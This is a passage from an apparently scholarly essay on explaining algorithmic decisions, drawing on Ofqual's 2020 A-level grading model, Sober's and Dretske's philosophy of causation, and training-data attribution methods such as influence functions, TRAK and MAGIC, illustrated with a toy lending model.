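One of Pamuk's cases is how England graded A-levels, its main school-leaving exams, in 2020, after the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Schools sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked their pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the teachers' grades to be too generous overall, and for larger groups its model used the rankings but not those grades.

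The model first predicted what share of a school's pupils would get each grade in a subject. In outline, the predicted share was

*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years, *q* is the share expected for this year's pupils, and *p* is the share expected for their predecessors. The model estimated *q* and *p* from national data on how earlier exam results relate to A-level grades. Finally, *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available. The model then gave out the grades in rank order, with adjustments that kept national results in line with earlier years.

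Suppose 20 pupils at a school take mathematics, and nobody there has recently got an A*, the top grade. If their earlier results are like those of their predecessors, *q* equals *p* and the predicted share of A*s is zero, so the best pupil won't get one, however good she is. If their earlier results are stronger, so that *q* is 10 per cent and *p* is 5 per cent, and *r* is 1, the predicted share is 5 per cent, and the one A* goes to the pupil the teachers ranked first.

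When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than those teachers had submitted. Four days later, after protests, the authorities let pupils have the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's.

Rawls's distinction fits the dispute well. Keeping grades comparable from year to year is a serious reason to have some method of standardising them, but it can't show that a particular girl deserved a B. Her own work counted towards her rank, but the grade given to that rank depended largely on former pupils' results. An A-level certifies what a pupil has achieved, so if her school's record pulled her grade below the standard of her own work, the grade misstated her achievement.

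The school's past results were an input to the decision, because anyone using the finished model would still have needed that school's results to work out a pupil's grade. The lender, by contrast, no longer needs borrower C's record once it has the slope. The closest thing to training data in the exam model was the national data behind *q* and *p*. That data also came from other pupils, but it supplied a general relationship between earlier and later results, which the model applied in the same way to every school.

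The objection to being judged by one's school therefore doesn't show that it is wrong to learn a rule from other people's results. If it did, it would also be wrong for a doctor to base a patient's prognosis on how earlier patients had fared. The objection does apply to a trained model that uses a person's school or postcode and lowers her score because of how others from there have done. It is also stronger against an award than against a forecast, such as a lender's prediction of what an applicant will do. Former pupils' results may be fair evidence of what a girl would probably have got in the exam, but her grade was supposed to record what she had done.

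## Whether the origin of a disposition explains a single outcome

The lender's applicant, like a pupil at a school with weak results, lost out partly because of what other people had done before her. A, B and C gave the slope its value, but the slope is the same for every applicant. How the lender arrived at it may therefore explain only how the lender generally behaves, not why this applicant didn't get a loan. Philosophers of biology have disagreed about a similar problem since the 1980s. They argue about whether natural selection, which may explain why most people have opposable thumbs, also explains why any particular person has them.

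### A classroom with a reading test

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom in which every child reads at a third-grade level because the school admits only children who pass a reading test. The test explains why nobody in the room reads less well, but it does not explain why any one child, say Sam, reads as well as he does. Sam reads well because somebody taught him, and he would read just as well if he had never taken the test.

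Sober thought that natural selection resembles the test. It affects which organisms survive and breed, and so which traits are common in a population, but each organism's own traits come from the genes it inherited and the way it developed. In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) describes Sober's view as the claim that selection cannot explain why an organism has the traits it does "rather than the very same individual having different traits".

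A school could also fill a room with good readers by admitting anyone and teaching them all. The teaching would then explain both why Sam can read and why the room is full of readers. Sober drew here on the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who distinguished groups that change because their members change from groups that change because some members leave more offspring than others.

In papers from 1988 and 1995, Karen Neander objected that natural selection is cumulative, whereas the school tests each child once. Suppose an improved eye needs two genetic changes, and the second occurs about once in a million births. If only a hundred animals carry the first change, the second will probably never occur in any of their young. If selection has spread the first change through a large population that has ten million young, about ten of the young will have both changes. Selection has then affected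 which combinations of traits arise, not only which ones last. Nothing like this happens in the classroom, because admitting Sam does not help the next child learn to read.

Sober can grant all of this and keep his claim. If selection had gone differently, other animals would have mated, and the animal with the improved eye would probably never have existed, rather than existing with a worse eye. So selection may explain why an animal with good eyes exists without explaining why that animal has good eyes rather than bad ones.

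This defence assumes that the same organism could not have had different parents. As Sober's critics have pointed out, population genetics doesn't need that assumption, so no finding about how evolution works will confirm or refute it. The debate has continued, with Bence Nanay publishing a prominent critique of Sober and Helgeson replying that Nanay had not addressed Sober's position.

### Picking a model and altering one

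Applying Sober's and Neander's arguments to model training is an extension that neither of them made. A useful place to start is the part of model-building that most resembles the reading test.

Suppose the lender fits two models to its three records, one a line through zero and the other a line free to start at any height. The squared errors total 3.21 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the lender keeps the second. This choice explains why the lender now uses a model that fits the records fairly well, but not why that model's slope is −0.5, because picking a finished model doesn't change its weights. Sober's argument applies here as it does to Sam.

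However, the applicant is asking about her own result rather than about the model, and the lender's choice of model affected that result. She scores 1 on the line the lender kept and would have scored 0.71 on the other. Similarly, if a pupil asks why his teacher is so strict, the school's hiring policy explains why he has a strict teacher, although it doesn't explain what made Mr Jones strict. Sober's argument limits what selection explains about the things selected, and that limit doesn't apply to the people who then have to deal with them.

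Gradient descent is more like the school that teaches everybody. It starts with one slope and changes it step by step until it settles at 0.357. Without C, the same starting slope would have ended up at 1. The records therefore explain why this model has a slope of 0.357 rather than 1, in the way that lessons explain why Sam can read. Both versions would have started from the same slope and formula, so they seem more like one child with two possible schoolings than two children of different parents. That is a reason to doubt the objection that a model trained without C would have been a different model. Sober's argument therefore applies to the choice among finished models, but doesn't obviously apply to gradient descent.

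A defender of the argument could try to show that gradient descent is a kind of selection, since some writers compare it to the survival of the fittest weights. *Learning and Selection* (2008), a philosophical paper about how people acquire beliefs, offers a test adapted from a definition by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn. On this definition, selection requires repeated cycles in which varying things are copied and their interactions with the environment cause some to be copied more than others. Without copying, the process is only sorting. For example, waves grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so a beach ends up with hard rocks, but the rocks have no descendants and their hardness has no function.

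By this test, Sober's classroom is an example of sorting, which is close to Neander's complaint about it. A single choice between two finished models is also sorting. Gradient descent fails the test for a different reason, which is that each step has only one slope and no alternatives to compare it with. The lender calculates from the records which way is downhill, rather than trying several slopes to see which does best.

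Some kinds of learning come closer. *Learning and Selection* describes a gardener who spends five years learning to grow good tomatoes. She tries two varieties, drops the worse one, tries more and less acid soil with the better one, and finally adds nutrients. Each hypothesis she keeps gives rise to modified versions. Even then, according to the paper, it is hard to say exactly what reproduces, because the hypothesis that succeeds becomes a belief and has no descendants. Developers sometimes use a similar method with models, copying the best ones, altering the copies at random, testing them and repeating the cycle. Neander's point would apply to that method, since the models that survive one round determine which variants exist in the next.

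The paper's most plausible case of learning by selection is a pigeon in a box. The pigeon scratches, turns and pecks at various things, and food appears whenever it happens to peck a button, so it pecks the button more and more often. The pecks that multiply all belong to one pigeon, and selection among them explains why that pigeon keeps pecking the button. So even if training turned out to select among a model's weights or outputs, it could still explain why that model has its dispositions. Whether the process is called selection matters less than whether it altered the model or only picked it out.

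### The thermostat and the general's car

Training can explain the slope, but the applicant asked why she was refused. The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps here. He developed it in work from *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to the chapter "Triggering and Structuring Causes" (2010).

A thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature in a house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the heater came on when it did. The structuring cause is the event that made this kind of trigger have this kind of effect, in this case an electrician wiring the thermostat to the heater. It explains why a fall in temperature turns on the heater instead of, say, opening the garage door.

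In the lender's case, the trigger is the arrival of the applicant's form, which stated that she had been in her job for two years. A refusal followed. The structuring causes are the earlier events that made two years in a job lead to a refusal: the lender's choice of a line through zero, the fitting of that line to A, B and C, and the decision to set the cut-off at 1.

Dretske's terms fit a trained model better than Mayr's do. Mayr's ultimate causes are evolutionary, so applying his terms to a model raises the awkward question of whether training is more like evolution or like growing up. A structuring cause can be an electrician's wiring, an animal's learning or natural selection. Dretske did distinguish learning from selection, along lines close to Sober's. He held that natural selection does not explain why a particular moth swerves away from a bat, because that moth's behaviour comes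 from the genes it has. An animal's own learning, by contrast, can explain why that animal behaves as it does. Training alters the model itself, so under this distinction it counts as learning.

Another of Dretske's examples shows why someone might care more about the structuring cause. A terrorist wires a bomb to a general's car, and the general dies when he turns the key. The general triggered the explosion, but anyone who asks who killed him wants to hear about the terrorist. A refused applicant is in a slightly similar position, since her own application triggered the refusal. If she is looking for someone to hold responsible, she will want to know who set up the rule. Unlike the terrorist, though, the lender may have done nothing wrong.

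Dretske used the distinction in a theory of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common objection to that theory. Critics said it explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but not what the state's content contributes on each occasion. The paper argues that Dretske's understanding of behaviour can be extended to mental states.

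Training accounts for a general connection between two years in the job and a refusal, and a similar objection to design-level explanation would be that this leaves out the applicant's own case. It leaves out little, because her refusal follows from that connection and the fact that her form said two years. The records affected her result only through the slope, so C's default had no separate effect on the day she applied.

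### Her refusal and another applicant's loan

Suppose a second applicant, with three years in his job, applied on the same day, scored 1.07 and got the loan. The woman hears about this and asks why she was refused when he was not.

The lender can't answer by describing its training. The same slope, which came from one objective and three borrowers, applied to both applicants, and a shared cause can't explain why their outcomes differed. Peter Lipton stated this as a general condition in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990): to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. The only such cause here is the one-year difference in the applicants' time in the job.

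The slope still matters to the comparison. The lender approves the man if three times the slope is at least 1, and refuses the woman if twice the slope is less than 1, so it treats them differently only if the slope is at least a third and less than a half. It would have refused them both with a slope of 0.3 and approved them both with a slope of 0.5. The extra year explains why he did better than she did, and the records explain why one year was enough for the lender to treat them differently.

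C's record is part of both histories, but it changed the outcome only for the woman. Without C, the slope would have been 1, and everyone with at least a year in the job would have got a loan, including her. The man would have scored 3 instead of 1.07, but he got his loan anyway. C's record therefore changed the decision only for people with at least one year and less than 2.8 years in the job. The woman can truthfully say that she was refused because of C's default, but the reason her result depended on C is again that she had spent two years in her job.

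An exception would arise if the lender had trained a separate model for each branch and the man had applied at another branch. The two applicants would then have faced different slopes, and the training records could be what distinguished her case from his. An organisation can create the same situation by changing its model from one month to the next without telling anyone.

An applicant who expected to get the loan and asks "Why me?" may be comparing her result with the one she expected, rather than with other people's results. In that case C is a good answer, because her result would have been different without C.

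### Refusals that shape later training

So far, the causes have run in one direction, from the records to the slope to the decision. In *Cause and effect in biology revisited* (2011), Kevin Laland and colleagues criticised Mayr's distinction, partly because causes in biology often run in a circle. The peacock's long tail evolved because peahens preferred it, and their preference evolved in response to the tails peacocks had. A peahen's choice of mate is a proximate cause of what happens that season, but it is also part of the evolutionary explanation of the tail. Organisms also alter their surroundings, and those changes affect which organisms do well. Laland and colleagues argued that an evolutionary explanation of such cases has to include where the selection pressures came from.

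Lending has a loop of this kind. A borrower's repayments become a training record, but the lender never learns what someone it refused would have repaid. Suppose the applicant would have repaid 2, as B did. If the lender had approved her and added her record to the other three, the slope would have risen from 5/14 to 9/18, or 0.5. The next applicant with two years in the job would then have scored 1 and got a loan, but because the lender refused the first, it will refuse the next one too.

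More data won't necessarily correct this. Suppose that from now on everyone with three years in the job repays 1, everyone with two years would repay 2, and the lender retrains the model after each loan. People with three years always score just over 1, so the lender keeps lending to them. After a hundred such loans the slope is 0.334, and someone with two years scores 0.67. The scores of the people who get loans now almost exactly match what they repay, so if the lender checks the model by comparing scores with repayments, it will find nothing wrong, although it is turning away people who would have repaid twice as much.

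Credit analysts address this problem with reject inference, a set of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. If this lender used its own line to make the estimates, it would record a repayment of 0.67 for each refused applicant with two years in the job. Those estimated records would lie exactly on the line, so adding them would not change the slope.

*The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, by Raphael Scholl and Massimo Pigliucci, defends a version of Mayr's distinction against the argument from reciprocal causation. Pigliucci, a philosopher of biology, summarises the defence in The Philosophers' Magazine. They object that reciprocal causation is always present, so pointing it out doesn't identify the cases in which it matters. It also misses some cases that interest researchers who study development. In their view, everyone agrees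 that the various causes exist, and the disagreement is about which ones an explanation should emphasise and which it can leave in the background.

Pigliucci would keep a "lean version" of the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, in which they answer different contrastive questions. A proximate cause explains why this bird flies south when another bird, identical except that it lacks a certain neural mechanism, does not. An ultimate cause explains why these birds fly south when a population with a different history of selection does not. This version does not imply that development is irrelevant to evolution. Mayr could leave development out of evolutionary explanations only because he assumed that variation arises equally in every direction. Where that assumption fails, as it often does, an evolutionary explanation has to include development. Brown similarly describes such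 assumptions as empirical bets about what holds in most cases, which no biologist takes to be true without exception.

The lean version also fits the lender's case. The loop doesn't blur the difference between the calculation and the training for any single decision, because a refusal can affect later models but not the slope that produced it. But anyone explaining a later model's slope may have to include the earlier refusals. Whether they can safely leave them out depends on the facts, as it does for Mayr's assumption. If the lender never retrains, there is no loop. If it refused people at random, it would lose some data without much distortion. And if repayment rose in a straight line from zero, the lender could learn the right slope from only the borrowers with many years in their jobs. The harm in the example comes from applying a line that is wrong for people with two years in the job,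 and then collecting no records from them that could correct it.

A design-level explanation is therefore useful to a later applicant. The lender may tell her, in good faith, that its experience doesn't support lending to people with so little time in the job. But it has records of a hundred loans to people with three years in the job and only one to a person with two, who repaid it in full. She couldn't learn this from the calculation, and it affects how seriously she should take her score.

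### What an experiment could settle

Some of these disagreements can be settled with evidence. Leave-one-out retraining shows whether the applicant would have got her loan without C's record in the training data. The lender could test whether its refusals have distorted the slope by lending to a few randomly chosen people below the cut-off and seeing whether they repay, although it would have to accept some losses. Its development records should show whether it altered one model or picked the best of several.

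Other disagreements would remain whatever an experiment showed. Suppose the applicant says she lost the loan because of C, and the lender says it was because she had only two years in her job. They may agree about every score that a different form or a different set of records would have produced, and differ only in the contrast they have chosen. Even so, the lender would be wrong to tell her that C had nothing to do with her refusal, and she would be wrong to say that C explained why the man with three years in his job got a loan and she did not.

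Sober and his critics disagree about what makes something the same individual. Experiments can't settle that question either, but it matters much less in lending than in biology. A biologist who asks why an animal has good eyes is asking about the animal itself, so it matters whether that animal could have existed without them. The applicant is asking about what happened to her. If the lender had trained without C, she would have got the loan whether we called the result the same model with a different slope or a different model.

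## How well attribution methods find the examples that mattered

Retraining without C shows whether C caused the applicant to be refused a loan, but a bank with three million past borrowers would have to estimate each one's influence. It could defend those estimates only if somebody had compared them with the results of retraining. Researchers have made many such comparisons, mostly on photographs and text. For large neural networks, the estimates matched retraining poorly until 2025, when a new method came close, though only for small changes to the data and with a lot of computation per case.

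### Scoring a method against retraining

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. The tester picks a case to explain, such as one photograph, and leaves out a random part of the training data, perhaps 1 per cent. She adds up the estimated influences of the missing examples to predict how the output on that photograph will change, then retrains the model without them and records the actual change. After doing this for a few hundred random subsets, she calculates the correlation between their ranking by predicted change and their ranking by actual change. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Testers average it over many cases.

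The lender can run a small version of this test by leaving out one borrower at a time. The influence function ranked the three borrowers in the same order as retraining did, so it gets a perfect 1. But it predicted that the applicant would score 1.17 without C, when she would have scored 2. If a loan required a score of 1.5, anyone relying on the estimate would have wrongly told her that the lender would have refused her even without C. The linear datamodeling score depends on the order of the effects and not their size, so a method can get a perfect score and still be wrong about a decision.

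The test also concerns groups of examples rather than single ones, and one per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 photographs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) work out that if the effects of the missing examples add up, the score is roughly the correlation between the estimated and true influences across the whole training set. That correlation can be high even when the method ranks the wrong photograph first.

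### Early doubts

Researchers soon tempered the hopes raised by Koh and Liang's method. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared its estimates with the results of retraining, using networks of different depths and widths. Their datasets ranged from Iris, a table of 150 flowers, to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. For some networks, accuracy depended on whether training had penalized large weights. Accuracy also varied a good deal from case to case, so a good average would not have told an applicant how far to trust the estimates for her own case.

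In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of the errors by splitting the gap between the estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. One part arises because training usually stops before the model fits its data as well as it can, and another because the formula assumes that effects are linear. They also found that the estimates are often good predictions of a different change, in which an engineer adjusts the finished model to stop fitting one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. Influence functions predict the result of that adjustment much better than they predict a model trained from the start without the example. That may be enough for an engineer looking for mislabelled records, but an applicant who hears that she would have got the loan "without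 C" will probably think of a model trained from the start without C.

*A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats an example's influence as a quantity that varies between training runs. The study found that a single example's effect was often smaller than the variation caused by the starting weights and by how training grouped the data. Few examples affected a prediction consistently, and the paper recommends trusting attributions only in those cases.

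### Predicting a new model or this one

Ilyas and Engstrom turned the point about chance into a formula. Let *f* be the output of a network retrained on a changed dataset, and *f̂* a method's prediction of that output. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

E[(*f̂* − *f*)²] = (*f̂* − E[*f*])² + E[(*f* − E[*f*])²].

The first term on the right is the gap between the prediction and the average output, and a better method can reduce it. The second is the variation in output between seeds, which no method can reduce because the data are the same whichever seed the developer uses. Suppose half of all seeds give an applicant a score of 0.9 and the other half 1.1. The best prediction is 1.0, which is always wrong by 0.1 and doesn't show whether she gets the loan.

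This second term can be large. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the variance due to chance with the variance due to the choice of training data. The typical ratio of the first to the second was 3.43 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. By their formula, chance divides the measured correlation by √(1 + *λ*/*R*), where *λ* is this ratio and *R* is the number of retrained models averaged for each subset. A method that predicted average behaviour perfectly would therefore score only about 0.48 on CIFAR-10 with one retrained model per subset, and 0.77 with five. Some of the low scores of older methods reflect noise in the test.

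Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the seed, which also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. After that, only a change to the training examples can change the output. They call this single-model attribution. Earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average without an example, while single-model attribution predicts how this particular model would have behaved without it. The applicant is asking about the model that refused her, so single-model attribution fits her question better. Perfect predictions for every seed would also give the average, but the behavior of individual models can't be recovered from the average alone.

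### Following one output back through training

The MAGIC method computes the influence function without the approximations that Koh and Liang needed for neural networks. It starts from the output to be explained and works backward through the training run one step at a time. At each step, it calculates how much an example moved the weights and how much a change in the weights at that point would affect the final output.

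The lender's model is small enough to show this. In the run that starts at a slope of 0 and stops after three steps, the applicant's final score is 0.45. At each step, C lowers the slope by 0.18 times its current value. Each later step leaves 72 per cent of what remains of that reduction.

| Step | Slope before the step | C's pull on the slope | Effect of that pull on the final score, per unit | C's contribution |
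|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.172 | −0.031 | 2 | −0.062 |
| 2 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 | −0.026 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 × 0.72 = 1.04 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.088, so the method predicts that her score would have been 0.088 higher without C. Training for three steps without C raises it by 0.094. TracIn, which credits each example with its immediate effect at each step, leaves out the 72 per cent and so counts the pull at step 2 in full.

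MAGIC computes a rate of change exactly. If the lender trains the model until that rate stops changing, MAGIC gives the influence function's earlier estimate, which is far smaller than C's real effect.

The approach works very well when the dataset is large and the change to it is small. Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and left out random sets of 1 per cent of the photographs. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, and predicted its error on exam questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC, a fast approximation to the influence function, had to be rescaled to fit on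 the same graph. Part of the difference comes from the setting, since the older methods are meant to predict average behaviour and this test used a single model. The Gemma result also covers only the fine-tuning examples, because what the model had learned from its original training text was held fixed.

Accuracy can fall as more training data is removed. When Chen and colleagues, a team that includes Ilyas, reran MAGIC on ResNet-9, the method scored 0.91 with 1 per cent of the photographs removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it scored above 0.99 in both tests.

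MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's weight change the output roughly in proportion. If the lender counts a record 2 per cent more heavily, the output should move about twice as far as it would for 1 per cent. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and no method that adds up the influences of single examples can predict well for them. Developers can often find a smooth version, but it takes work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This ignores the examples' effects during those steps. To use MAGIC on its own model rather than a substitute, a bank would probably have to choose a suitable procedure before training and keep a full record of the run.

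### Five hundred refusals

For a single case, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once, and in the CIFAR-10 test TRAK and EK-FAC took far longer than MAGIC. But MAGIC needs another pass through the whole training run for each further case, so a bank explaining 500 refusals would need 500 passes. The older methods need hardly any more computation as cases are added.

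Chen and colleagues tried to reduce computation by tracing blends of several cases in one pass and then separating the results. The higher-scoring of their two methods reached 0.45 with 100 passes for 500 photographs, and 0.34 with 50 passes. Blending therefore lost at least half the accuracy. Their other method reproduced the full table of influences much more closely, with an overall error of 16 per cent against 78 per cent, but scored only 0.34 with 100 passes. Cases with very large influences dominate the overall error, so a method can have a low overall error by getting those cases right, even if it does badly on most of the others. A bank should ask for accuracy case by case, since the typical applicant may be one of the others.

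In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) train small add-ons to a language model instead of tracing its weights. Each add-on imitates the effect of training on a different subset of the data. They then look for a short list of examples that would account for the add-ons' effects on one output. For the original training of language models, they report the highest linear datamodeling score among the methods they compared, at more than 12 times the speed of the strongest competing methods. The calculation assumes that few examples matter to any one output, which may not hold for a bank where thousands of ordinary borrowers each had a slight effect.

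Checking a method now takes less computation as well. Vary and colleagues use two retrained models per subset to estimate the noise and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-run score with between a half and a fifth of the retraining. With another correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score as 96 had before. These reductions don't improve the attributions, but they make it more realistic for a lender to test a method on its own model instead of trusting results from photographs.

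### Exact answers that disagree

Better estimates would not remove every disagreement about which examples mattered. Li and colleagues point out that an influence has a definite value only once someone has specified the behaviour to be explained, the change made to the example, and the retraining that follows. They varied these choices in tests on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, using a form of logistic regression simple enough to let them compute the effects almost exactly. Each run used 20,000 training pictures, and the researchers ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence for each of 1,000 test pictures. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders.

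| What varied | Rankings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Error on the picture; lead of the right class over its closest rival | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Error on the picture; raw score of the right class | 0.41 |
| Change | Removing the example; the smallest increase in its weight | 0.98 |
| Change | Removing the example; the largest increase in its weight | 0.77 |
| Retraining | One further step; five further steps | 0.96 |
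| Retraining | One further step; letting the model settle | 0.04 |

The choice of measure can change whether a training picture appears to have helped or hurt, as well as where it ranks. When Li and colleagues switched from measuring the error to measuring the raw score of the right class, only 57 per cent of the training pictures kept the same sign.

To make "these examples caused your refusal" a claim that anyone could check, a lender would have to say something like "if we had trained the same model in the same way without these records, your score would have been above 1."

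One of the three choices, which measure of the model's behaviour to explain, should be easier for a lender than it was for the researchers. They prove that two measures which always rise and fall together rank the examples identically. The clothing model had ten classes, so its measures could rank the examples differently. For a lender's model that compares a single score with a cut-off, the score is the obvious measure to explain, and using the distance from the cut-off instead would give the same ranking.

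The choice is harder for a language model that writes a verdict and its reasons. Li and colleagues took 5,000 school science questions, gave 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation copied from a different question, and fine-tuned a model on the full set. Measuring influence on the answer identified the wrong-answer examples well, with scores between 0.64 and 0.94, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. Measuring influence on the explanation lowered those scores to between 0.11 and 0.13 but made the copied explanations easier to find. An employer that traced the whole text of a rejection might therefore find the examples that shaped its wording but miss the ones that led to the verdict.

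### Many records with the same lesson

Some tests plant the cause, so researchers know the right answer. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, added a small black-and-white pattern to 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training photographs and gave each of those photographs a wrong label. The trained network then misclassified nearly every photograph that carried the pattern. Each class had 50 planted photographs to find. An influence-function method ranked 6 per cent of them in its top 50, and TRAK ranked 1 per cent, no better than chance. A simpler method, which looked for training photographs that the network represented in a similar way, found 98 per cent.

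Tailor and colleagues' own method found them all. It ranks examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without them. But its score for a single example has no sign, so an applicant couldn't use it to learn whether a past borrower had counted for or against her.

Similarity did well here because the pattern was conspicuous and was the true cause. It failed in a test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which taught a language model invented facts and tried to trace its answers to the documents that contained them. TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact was taught by one document, but less than 10 per cent when each was taught by 50 differently worded documents. Much of the loss came from averaging over every word of a document when only a few words stated the fact. Changing how the words were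 scored and counting only the highest-scoring ones raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

No scoring can fix the problem that duplicate records pose for leave-one-out retraining. If the lender had two borrowers like C, the applicant would score 0.43. Removing one of them would raise her score to 0.71, which is still a refusal, and removing both would raise it to 2. Banks have many similar defaulters on file, so this is probably common, which is a reason to look for influential groups instead of a single borrower.

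### From photographs to loan files

Lenders and employers often use data in tables, so the evidence from photographs may not apply. A scorecard based on logistic regression, like Koh and Liang's hospital model, is the easiest case, because its objective has one lowest point.

Many organisations instead use boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. MAGIC doesn't apply to ordinary trees. A tree might divide borrowers at three years in the job because that division best fits the training data. Giving C slightly more weight will usually leave the division where it is, but if the weight keeps increasing, the division will at some point jump. There is therefore no steady rate of change for MAGIC to use.

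*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) adapted other methods to tree models and tested them on 22 real datasets. Its version of TracIn did at least as well as earlier methods for trees and was about ten thousand times faster. Leave-one-out retraining reliably found the single most influential example but was poor at finding the most influential group, as expected from the case of the two defaulters. These results are more relevant to a lender than any score on CIFAR-10. However, they only compare how well the methods find influential records, so a lender would still have to check whether a given record had changed the outcome for a given refused applicant.

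Attribution is hardest when an employer screens people with a closed language model rented from another company, because the employer has neither the weights nor the training data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what an outsider can do with partial access. They assume throughout that she has the training data, because without a list of candidates there is nothing to attribute an output to. If she also knows the general type of network, she can train a substitute of the same type and trace its outputs instead, with useful results even if the substitute differs in size. Substitutes of a different type failed, even when the researchers trained them to copy the original's answers.

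An employer that rents a model can't identify influential examples from its original training, and only the developer could try. The employer may do better with data it supplied itself. If it fine-tuned the model on its own past hiring decisions, it could pay to repeat the fine-tuning without some of those records and compare the two models' verdicts. Unless the developer let it fix the random seed, it would have to fine-tune several times with the records and several times without them to separate their effect from chance.

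### Checking one claim about one refusal

A bank can check a claim about one borrower with a single further training run, rather than three million retrained models. It can use an attribution method to pick a candidate record, then retrain with that record's weight set to zero. It keeps the seed, the order of the other records, the training method and the cut-off the same, and sees whether the applicant now gets the loan. Setting the weight to zero is better than deleting the record, because a deletion could shift the order of everything after it.

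If the decision changes, the record made the difference for this model. To claim more than that, the bank would have to repeat the comparison with other seeds. It should also remove other records chosen at random, one at a time. An applicant just below the cut-off might get the loan after almost any small change to the data, in which case singling out one borrower would be misleading.

The same procedure works for a group of examples. Tailor and colleagues applied it to 100 photographs that a network had classified correctly. For each photograph, they removed the training examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the network from scratch and recorded whether it now got the photograph wrong. A bank that tries larger and larger groups will often find one whose removal reverses the decision, so it should report the size of the group and how often removing a random group of the same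 size also reverses it. If removing 200 chosen records reverses a refusal and removing 200 random ones almost never does, the bank has evidence that the chosen records mattered. It still couldn't say that only those records mattered, since removing a different 200 might have the same effect.

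## When the same data could have produced the opposite decision

If a bank removes 200 records, retrains its model, and finds that a refusal has been reversed, it learns something about its data only if retraining with all the records would have produced the refusal again. It might not have, because a different random seed can sometimes reverse a decision even when the objective and the records are the same. In that case, neither the objective nor the records explain why the applicant got one result rather than the other.

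### A valley with a flat floor

The invented lender minimised squared error, which gave it a single best slope. Suppose it had instead added up the plain gaps between prediction and repayment, ignoring their sign. This is called absolute error, and it is a common choice because it gives less weight to extreme cases. For any slope *w* from 0 to 1, the total is

(1 − *w*) + (2 − 2*w*) + 3*w* = 3.

Every slope from 0 to 1 has a total error of 3, and every slope outside that range has a larger total error. Inside the range, A and B together pull the slope up exactly as hard as C pulls it down, so if gradient descent starts there, the slope doesn't change. The seed determines the starting slope. One run may return a slope of 0.4, which gives the applicant a score of 0.8 and a refusal. Another may return 0.9, which gives her a score of 1.8 and the loan. She needs a slope of at least 0.5, so if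 the starting slopes are spread evenly over the range, half of all runs lead to a refusal.

A complete description of the lender's objective and all three borrowers would fit both results equally well. The lender could still show the applicant the calculation, but any advice based on it would also depend on the seed. With a slope of 0.4 she needs 2.5 years in her job, and with 0.9 she needs about 1.1.

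C's default still matters, because without C the best slope is 1 and she gets the loan whatever the seed. With C, she has an even chance. After a run that returned 0.4, the lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan without C, and also that she would have got it with a luckier seed. The seed makes no difference to a man with six months in his job, because he scores at most 0.5 on any slope in the range and the lender always refuses him.

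Exact ties are rare in real data. If C had spent 3.01 years in the job, a slope of 0 would have the lowest total error, 3, but a slope of 0.9 would have a total of 3.009. The lender would have little reason to expect such a small difference to hold for future borrowers. Researchers therefore compare all the models that do nearly as well as the best one. They call it model multiplicity when several models fit the same data about equally well but decide some cases differently.

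### How often good models disagree

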